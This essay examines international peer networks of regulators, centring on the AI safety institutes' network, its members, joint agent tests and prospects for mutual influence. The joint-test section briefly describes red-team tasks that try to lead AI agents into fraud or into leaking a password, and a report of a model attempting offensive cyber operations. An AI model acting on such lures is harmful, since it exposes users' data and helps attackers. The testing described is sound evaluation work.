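Some critics worry that networks will influence policy too much. Voters can remove a government that adopts a bad banking rule, but not the foreign supervisors whose respect its officials wanted to keep, and those supervisors won't pay if one of the country's banks fails. The objection is strongest when an agency acts under powers it already has, because no minister or parliament has approved the particular change, and weaker when the change needs a law. The problem grows as regulators become more autonomous, since the knowledge that helps German regulators shape policy also makes it harder for their ministries to supervise them.

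Officials may not notice that they are deferring to foreign colleagues. Alvarez supposes that they sincerely believe they are pursuing the national interest. If so, a minister who asks about their motives will learn very little. Alvarez also finds it paradoxical to use pressure to conform to promote human rights, which include people's right to make their own decisions. Goodman and Jinks reply that the human rights norms being spread include self-determination and political dissent. They add that acculturation is hard to abuse, because people stop identifying with a group that manipulates them. Their first reply hardly applies to banking standards, which don't concern self-government.

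Close peers can also make the same mistake. Suppose three supervisors each have a one-in-five chance of misjudging a new kind of loan. If they judge independently, all three will be wrong only once in 125 cases (0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008). If two of them follow the third, all three will be wrong once in five. Supervisors' trust in banks' own risk models under Basel II may be an example. But bankers had wanted the same rules, so deference among supervisors was at most part of the cause.

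Slaughter took the democratic objection seriously and proposed remedies in both of her 2004 works. She wanted governments to treat international work as an ordinary part of an official's job, so that officials would answer for it at home as they do for the rest of their work. She also wanted networks to make their activities visible to legislators and citizens, and legislators to form networks of their own. She argued that networks are easier to control than a world authority would be, because their members remain national officials subject to national law.

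Her proposals would help, but publicity would reduce the privacy that helped the EU ambassadors and the Basel supervisors speak frankly. Politicians would also have to take an interest, which they were slow to do with Basel II even though the Committee had published its proposals for comment.

Slaughter proposed guarding against uniformity with a principle of "legitimate difference", under which regulators respect foreign rules that differ from their own as long as the rules share the same basic aims. This would reduce the risk that all countries make the same mistake, because some would keep a different approach and others could see how it worked. It would also weaken peer pressure, because an official whose country departs from the standard has less reason to feel embarrassed if colleagues regard the departure as legitimate.

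## What AI safety institutes do together

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems, have a much younger network than bank supervisors or securities regulators. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

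The *Mission Statement* (2024) is the founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has four aims: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each aim begins with "We plan" and is qualified by some form of "as appropriate". Members also intended to pursue the aims only "in line with our mandates", and those mandates have since diverged further.

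### Different mandates and new names

The EU's member is the European Commission's AI Office, which also supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The British institute tests models and advises the government but does not regulate companies. Australia's industry department took part in the 2025 joint test and brought in the national science agency, a university institute and two other outside organizations.

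The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and the centre's new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus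 Areas* (2026), Lutnick also asked CAISI to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI's purpose in the network is to promote technical practices that favour innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The network therefore includes one body that applies regulation to American companies and another whose government wants it to resist such regulation. Their staff can still agree on how to measure a model's abilities but may disagree about what a government should do with the result.

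The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The British and American bodies had already dropped the word from their names, while those of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had kept it. The other members may have thought measurement a more sensible focus, or they may have wanted to keep the United States involved. The official statements give only the first kind of reason, but they would do so in either case.

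### How often members meet

The network has met at least four times, usually alongside a large research conference.

| Date | Place | Network activity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Launch and first joint test |
| February 2025 | Paris | Second joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Directors' meeting and results of the third joint test |
| December 2025 | San Diego | Technical workshops and change of name |
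| February 2026 | India | Meeting planned at the AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Meeting and first best-practice document |

If Paris and India count as meetings, there were six in twenty months, or one every four months on average. Without them, the average gap was nearly seven months. The EU ambassadors, who meet every week, have far more contact than this, and the Basel Committee's members probably have more too.

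Attendance has also been uneven. The Australian Department of Industry listed representatives of nine members at the Vancouver meeting, but none from Kenya. Only one of the nine people it named in the group's photograph, Akiko Murakami of Japan's institute, is also among the 70 contributors to the joint test whose results the network published that week. Directors and testers therefore seem to have mostly separate contacts. Any peer pressure among the testers could affect an institute's decisions only through their directors.

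Some members also work in pairs. In June 2026 Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed the third joint test with their own test of how agents can expose sensitive data during routine use. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would hold regular technical exchanges and explore exchanging staff. Officials who spent months in a foreign institute would have the kind of daily contact that Freyburg studied in Morocco and that the network's meetings do not provide.

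### The third joint test

The first two joint tests examined models that answer questions. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), members used the second to study how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third test examined AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test in enough detail to show how the institutes worked together.

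| | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | United Kingdom, EU and Australia |
| Models | Two as agents and two as judges, with one closed and one open model in each pair | Two open models as agents |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking puzzles |

The United States helped lead the first test but did not take part in the second or third. Even so, the cybersecurity testers used a version of one set of puzzles that CAISI had written.

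Members drew most of the tasks for the leak and fraud tests from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a hidden trap, such as posting the tweets in a file when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so a successful fraud caused no real harm.

The members then translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the agents and sent the results to the other institutes, whose annotators decided whether each agent had behaved safely. The two judge models graded the same behaviour separately. On average across the languages, the larger agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent. One judge model disagreed with the human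 annotators on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent, and both were usually more lenient.

Annotators who knew the language could explain scores that would otherwise have been misleading. In some of the Farsi tasks, agents appeared to resist malicious instructions better than in English. The Canadian team concluded that this was because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

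### How the institutes handled disagreements

Members had to decide how much of each tool's computer code to translate. They agreed to follow the usual coding practice in each language, which left each institute free to decide what was usual. The Canadian team kept the names of tools in English but wrote people's names in Persian script. Singapore's Hindi version replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one. Some tools still failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

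The testers also had difficulty with the instructions for the judge models. The first version described only ways to fail, so some successful outcomes counted as failures, and the testers rewrote it to define passes too. France also objected that the instructions required the judge to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It wrote an alternative and tried it on a model of its own, while the main test kept the shared version.

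Annotators disagreed about the right answer to some tasks, such as whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some were also more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Discussion reduced these differences but did not remove them. Seah and colleagues recommend that future testers agree on what counts as a pass before they start.

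France also doubted that a single pass rate meant much. Refusing counts as a pass on a malicious task but a failure on an innocent one, so an overall rate combines two opposite kinds of behavior. The joint report acknowledges that separate rates for the two kinds of task may be more meaningful, but it still gives overall rates.

The institutes' joint work looks more like persuasion than acculturation, because members gave technical reasons and sometimes changed the method in response. France could depart from the common approach and have its version included in the report. But the participants wrote the report themselves, and they would be unlikely to record in a joint publication that someone gave way to avoid looking incompetent.

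In the cybersecurity tests, the British, European and Australian teams first ran both models with the same settings. Each then changed some settings, such as how much text the agent could process or which tools it had. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text, produced almost no extra successes. Some failures were due to the tests themselves. One puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

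The network has not published any report of another joint test by the whole group since July 2025. Its members' joint work since then has mostly been on written guidance.

### Guidance for other evaluators

In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement from the San Diego workshops, which are listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They also agreed that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures.

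Members left other questions open, and three institutes later published their own answers to some of them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes those answers. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just the models inside them, and France wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model.

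The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for the Seoul meeting in July. It covers tests that a computer grades, often with another language model. It recommends comparing the computer's grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. The disagreements in the third joint test show that this is worthwhile.

The document is narrower than the network's earlier work. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also leaves out how to interpret results, even though the 2024 mission statement listed this as an example of shared guidance. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents in later documents.

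The document shows American influence, although the United States was absent from two joint tests. It builds most notably on NIST's guidance, which was still a draft in February, and takes its three principles for designing a test from that draft. Raustiala found a similar pattern in securities regulation, where rules spread from the SEC to other agencies. However, the AI document also directs evaluators to British and Singaporean testing software, and members may have followed NIST's draft because it was the most complete text available.

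### What could embarrass a member

The network does not grade its members or review their conduct, whereas the Basel Committee sends teams to compare a country's rules with its standards. Nothing the network publishes binds its members, and an institute could test models badly, or stop testing them, without breaking a network rule. The best-practice document is for outside evaluators, so it sets no standard that members have promised to meet.

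Members can see some of one another's work. In the third joint test, institutes signed the chapters on their languages, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgements of the English results. This was the closest the members came to reviewing one another. Specialists abroad could have seen careless annotation, although the published cybersecurity results are grouped by model and do not compare the institutes' runs.

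The joint report contains errors that a technical body would not want its peers to find. Its detailed analysis finds that Model E did worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the reversal. The Canadian and French chapters also give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1 and 60 percent, perhaps because the testers treated unclear cases differently. Neither discrepancy changes the main conclusions.

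Members' later reports could also embarrass them. A report with no estimate of uncertainty would contradict a point they had all endorsed, and a Canadian report that kept ordinary methods secret would contradict the Canadian institute's own argument for openness.

These outputs all concern the quality of an institute's testing, and none requires the institute to explain to colleagues why its government allowed a dangerous model onto the market or abandoned a law on AI. Even strong peer pressure inside the network might therefore improve testing without changing what governments do about the results.

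Some governments want an international body with more authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members in September to consider a body that would set standards and verify compliance. Among the network's members, Australia, Canada, Singapore and the Commission supported the call, while Britain, France, Japan and the United States did not sign.

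On 9 November nine governments signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which recognizes that the network can help make test methods and results more comparable. Four of the nine, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, have institutes in the network. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository. If the four governments do this, their institutes' results will be much easier to compare, and weak work will be harder to overlook. The United States did not sign, so its institute could stay out of the comparison.

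## Whether AI institute and ministry staff could become a peer community

The network of AI institutes gives its members few ways to embarrass one another. That could change, since the Basel Committee began to grade its members nearly forty years after it was founded. But grades would matter only to officials who cared what their foreign colleagues thought. The studies of ambassadors, regulators and bank supervisors suggest that officials come to care when they work together often, stay in their jobs, share a profession and can see one another's conduct. They also need enough autonomy at home to act on what they learn, and there must be no other group whose opinion matters more to them. The EU ambassadors meet most of these conditions. Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima had little autonomy, and their careers depended on colleagues in their own ministry.

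No one seems to have published a survey or interview study on whose opinion matters to institute staff. The existing evidence consists of a few individual accounts and information about who the staff are, where they came from and how their governments have treated them.

### Testers who share a profession

The institutes meet the condition of shared expertise best. The AI Security Institute, Britain's member of the network, has advertised for research scientists with a strong publication record, so successful applicants have already won other researchers' approval. Its American counterpart employs machine learning engineers, specialists in cyber and biological security, and measurement scientists. These specialists can judge a foreign colleague's work by reading it. The network also meets alongside machine learning conferences that many of them would attend anyway.

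The network as a whole does little practical work together, but some pairs of members do more. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Staff at the two bodies can also compare their results in the documents that AI companies publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the Americans, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An American tester may well find this galling. Officials who seek status want this kind of public credit, although here it comes from the companies rather than the network. The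 lists are a poor measure of skill, because the American body has far less money and may have reported problems that nobody published.

### Staff who come and go

The American body, CAISI, changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

| | United Kingdom | United States |
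|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a two-year loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British number |
| Head in November 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Vacancies in autumn 2026 | Eight notices, at least four of them only inviting expressions of interest | None in any of the six teams |

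At the British institute in London, the highest salary below the most senior level is £145,000 a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do what some call a government "tour of duty". People on a tour of duty expect to leave. The institute has existed for only three years, so none of its staff have been there for the five years that the EU ambassadors stay on average.

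The AI Security Institute's leadership has already changed considerably. In June 2026 the institute listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September, and Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons. By the end of November the institute had new directors, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026).

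The contacts these people made may still be useful after they leave. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott, an earlier director of the institute, had been appointed to head the taskforce. Both now work closer to the prime minister than they would as testers. If they still care what foreign colleagues think, their promotions have given them more power to act on those views.

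The American centre has had less continuity. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and dropped him within days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, then took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A foreign director trying to build a good relationship with the American one would have had to start again with three people in about four months.

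Specialists may stay longer than directors. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still the American centre's head of AI safety in July. But the centre has lost other staff, and neither country seems to publish turnover figures for its testers, so it is hard to tell how many of the people who ran the joint tests remain.

### Company researchers as a rival reference group

Institute staff may care more about researchers at AI companies than about foreign officials. Many used to work with them. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Christiano led work on model alignment at OpenAI. People also move the other way. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, resigned in September 2026 as chair of a British research funding agency because of a role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary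 committee said questions remained about conflicts of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Testers also deal with companies as part of the job. The British red team simulates attacks on models. When it breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the company, which reports back on its fixes. The American centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government and has an office in San Francisco. A tester in either body probably talks to company researchers much more often than to colleagues in Tokyo or Nairobi.

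An official who admired company researchers would not necessarily be lenient. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They took a public position together even though their firms compete, which suggests that company researchers have some community of their own. An official who wanted these researchers' respect might push for more oversight than ministers like.

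Irving's account of leaving, *Reflections on AISI*, suggests how an official's outlook can change after a move. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a company. Two years later he called this a "bad take" and attributed it partly to his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks company safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, in part because of groupthink. The change fits acculturation, since he dropped his old colleagues' view after he stopped working among them. It also fits persuasion, because he gives reasons for it, such as the useful independent research he had seen. His account is limited evidence, since he is one senior scientist and was writing partly to recruit his successor.

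Self-selection would complicate any larger study. People who turn down several million dollars to work for a government probably believed in public oversight before they arrived. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Even if a survey found that institute staff trust governments more than company staff do, it would not show that the job caused the difference.

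Companies can also exert material pressure, because the British institute has no legal right to test a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time by releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A tester who softens a report may fear the disapproval of former colleagues, which would be acculturation, or the loss of access to the next model, which would be coercion.

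Researchers could separate the two by comparing reports on models that companies control with those on models that anyone can download, since no company can withhold the second kind. Kimi K3 is openly available, but it would be a poor test case by itself because it is Chinese, which gave British and American testers political reasons to be blunt.

Company influence could look like peer influence between governments. If testers in Britain, Canada and Japan all take their methods from the same few companies, their institutes will grow more alike even if their staff don't care about one another. A study of the network would need to measure each institute's contact with companies as well as with other members.

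### How secrecy hides conduct from foreign colleagues

Foreign colleagues can't disapprove of work they never see. The Star reports that the British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. An engineer at an American company may therefore read a British report that the Japanese and Kenyan institutes never receive. In the inequality for standing, the chance *p* that a lapse is noticed is higher among company researchers than among foreign officials, which gives testers another reason to worry about the companies' disapproval first.

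Access is just as uneven. In the spring of 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos. The other members could read its published findings but couldn't repeat the tests. According to The Star, even the British testers aren't told how companies train their leading models. The institute, however, advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their safety measures and withhold the rest.

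Political decisions in the United States have reduced what outsiders can see. In June 2026, officials told the country's centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The pause did not cover everything, since the joint findings on Kimi K3 still came out in July. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

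The same order created a classified testing process. It made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) responsible for the process, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. None of these agencies belongs to the AI institutes' network. If the most important American tests move there, foreign testers will no longer see them, and some of the centre's own staff may not either.

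Classification shuts out some foreigners more than others. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, so their testers could probably discuss material that they would have to keep from Kenya or South Korea. These four could form a closer group inside the network, much as Slaughter expected small committees to do inside large organizations. The other members would then feel little pressure from the best-informed testers, because the two groups would seldom meet.

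### Political control in Washington and London

American testers had little influence over their government's largest intervention in AI so far. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took them offline. The American centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a contest among people the president listens to, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Even if the testers had cared intensely about their standing in London or Ottawa, the outcome would probably have been the same.

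The government also controls who leads the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Either way, his successors have reason to consider what the White House thinks of their associates, and a close friendship with foreign regulators could count against them.

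The American centre is officially a research unit that reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring more money and attention. Both could be right, since testers close to the president would have more direct influence on policy but less freedom to disagree with him in front of foreign colleagues.

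The British institute has more influence, although it has no regulatory powers either. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give it some, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and until September its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Irving writes that the institute earned more freedom as it produced results. Ministers can take that freedom back, but so far a change of prime minister has brought some of the institute's people closer to the centre of government.

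### Officials in ministries

Ministry staff draft laws and negotiate international commitments, so peer pressure on them could affect policy more directly than peer pressure on testers. They also have more places to meet. Governments held AI summits at Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Personal representatives of the G7 leaders meet several times a year to prepare the group's summits. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has a standing working party on AI governance, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member.

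These venues differ in how likely the same people are to return. Each AI summit has had a different host, with its own staff and priorities. The G7's presidency also changes every year. The OECD's working party most closely resembles a regulatory network, because national specialists return to the same texts between summits. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many delegates return to any of these meetings, though a researcher could compile one from attendance lists.

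Recent personnel changes suggest that the number may be low at senior levels. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were the main architects of the Trump administration's AI policy, but by June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Influence was passing to a broader group of officials and aides, many with other responsibilities. Britain changed prime ministers that summer, and in September it began looking for a new AI adviser to the prime minister.

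Ministry officials also have much less freedom than testers. A tester can accept a colleague's argument about how to grade an answer without consulting anyone, but a diplomat needs approval from their government to accept a new sentence in a declaration. At the Paris summit in 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, whatever their officials had agreed or hoped for in the preparations. Beyers found that EU delegates with vague instructions had more room to pursue a common solution. Instructions on technical points, such as how to define a serious AI incident, may be vague enough to allow this, but instructions on binding limits probably are not.

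Senior politicians can feel the pressure themselves. At the G7 summit in 2026, allies called for global cooperation on safety standards while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stood beside Trump, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both men were also at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's models, so the request reached people with the power to act on it, which rarely happens at a testers' workshop. But cabinet members answer to the president and deal with their foreign counterparts mostly on other subjects, so disapproval over AI would be a small part of those relationships.

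Companies take part in some of these venues too. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, The Next Web reported. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. A ministry official who works on such a text has to impress company executives as well as foreign officials.

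### China outside the network

China is not a member of the AI institutes' network. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025. The association brings together existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. A foreign institute therefore has no single Chinese body to pair with, and an academic who speaks for the association may have little influence over the ministries that regulate AI.

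Official contacts with China have been limited. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit, and Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), in October 2026 Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, still listed dialogue with China among the priorities for a new White House task force.

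Scientists have met more regularly than officials. Senior Chinese and Western researchers have gathered at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, including in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and have signed joint statements on dangers that AI should never be allowed to pose. Some of them advise their governments. Such meetings can build a shared vocabulary, but attendees have chosen to spend their time on AI safety, so their agreement is weak evidence that the meetings persuaded them.

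Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. From 1988, when China had few arms control specialists, its weapons scientists met regularly with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories also began exchanges on subjects such as verification. These contacts helped create a group of Chinese experts who could negotiate on technical matters. But the laboratory exchanges, which were the more practical of the two, ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American nuclear secrets. AI exchanges would be at least as vulnerable to such accusations, since both governments treat the technology as a source of military and commercial power.

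In Johnston's account of the test ban, China's leaders cared about their standing as a responsible power, especially among developing countries. The AI institutes' network has only one African member and none from Latin America, and a rebuke from it would come mostly from the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders could easily dismiss that as rivalry. Criticism in the UN dialogue from countries that China claims to speak for might be harder to dismiss.

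Inviting China into the network would give Chinese testers a reason to care what the other members think. Goodman and Jinks favour admitting laggards for this reason. But one of the American centre's aims in the network is to counter authoritarian influence, and members would probably speak less frankly about weaknesses in their own countries' models with China present. It might be easier for Chinese and foreign testers only to run the same public tasks on openly available models and compare results.

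### Who expects a community and who doubts it

People who have worked with the institutes give the most hopeful accounts. Irving says he has seen technical reasoning inform important policy choices many times, both in his own institute and in talks with other governments. In his first days he helped word the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also says much of this work happens behind the scenes, so outsiders have to rely on his account.

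Australia is a case that outsiders can partly check. Leung visited its government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, who directs a technology programme at an Australian research centre and helped organize the visit, told the *New York Times* (in an article republished by *The Star*) that the British institute had become a template for others. The timing is consistent with the visit having had an influence, but Australia had belonged to the network since 2024 and may already have been planning a centre. It could also have simply mimicked the British model without caring about Leung's opinion.

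The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that specialists who share knowledge and policy goals across borders, whom he called an epistemic community, can shape what governments want when politicians face a problem they don't understand. This is a broader reason for optimism, because AI testing fits his description fairly well. Few ministers can tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach.

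Doubters reply that politicians may not consult the specialists or may ignore them. Transformer's main complaint is that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to heed the American centre. Verdier's argument about financial networks also applies here, since a government whose companies lead the field has a lot to lose from strict common rules, and testers can't compensate it for that loss.

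The two sides disagree mostly about how often politicians will need expert help. A serious accident would increase demand for it, but the dispute over Mythos shows that a government can also respond to alarm by moving decisions further from its testers. Similarly, bank supervisors had decades of close contact, but politicians still settled the most expensive questions.

### Ways to strengthen a peer community

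Governments that want a stronger community could change some of these conditions without a treaty. The options differ in what they would improve and who would object.

| Option | Condition it would improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secondments of six months or more | Practical work together | Small institutes lose scarce staff, and security rules keep foreigners out of some work |
| Rotating peer review | Conduct that peers can see | Senior staff time, and a risk that reviewers go easy on one another |
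| Published comparisons of methods | Conduct that peers can see | Weak results could lead an institute to withdraw |
| Publication terms in agreements with companies | Visible conduct and less dependence on companies | Companies may refuse access |

Secondments most closely resemble the Twinning projects in Morocco, and Britain and Canada are already exploring such exchanges. The American centre employs only US citizens, so a foreign tester would need some other status to work there and probably could not see classified work. The British institute is more open to foreign staff, and an American leads its red team.

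Secondments would also take a long time to link all the institutes. Ten members form 90 possible routes from one institute to another, so if each institute sent one person abroad a year, covering every route once would take nine years. Many of the earliest visitors would have left their jobs by then. Members might do better to concentrate on a few pairs of institutes that work on the same kind of test. They could also ask returning staff to teach the methods to colleagues, so that the knowledge stays when those staff leave.

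Rotating peer review could follow the model of the IAEA's missions, with testers from three or four institutes spending a week or two at another. At two reviews a year, the network would visit every member in five years. Reviewers could look at how a host chooses its tests, records its results and responds to pressure from companies, all without seeing dangerous prompts. The experience of Japan's nuclear regulator suggests that the network should publish the findings and set the date of the follow-up visit in advance, because polite advice without either had little effect. If an institute changes directors every few months, however, the person who promised improvements may have left by the time the reviewers return.

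Published comparisons would cost less. Every institute could run the same tasks on one openly available model and publish its scores beside the others', with an explanation of any differences. The third joint test came close to this, but it did not separate the institutes' runs in its cybersecurity results. Using an open model avoids most confidentiality problems, since no company has to grant permission. But a poor score might reflect a small budget, and an institute that expected to look bad could decline to take part. Publishing each institute's resources alongside its results would make the comparison fairer.

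Agreements with companies could also protect testers' right to publish. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They asked companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and to allow redactions only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy. They also asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and share how their conclusions differ. The letter was not written for government institutes, but the same terms would let foreign colleagues see more of the institutes' work. Companies that cooperate voluntarily might respond by offering less access, so the terms would be easier to obtain if several governments asked for them together.

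None of these options would give testers more autonomy at home, which depends on national law and budgets. In the United States, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. Transformer reported in July that the bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, and foreign colleagues could expect it to still exist in a few years, although a president could still replace the director.
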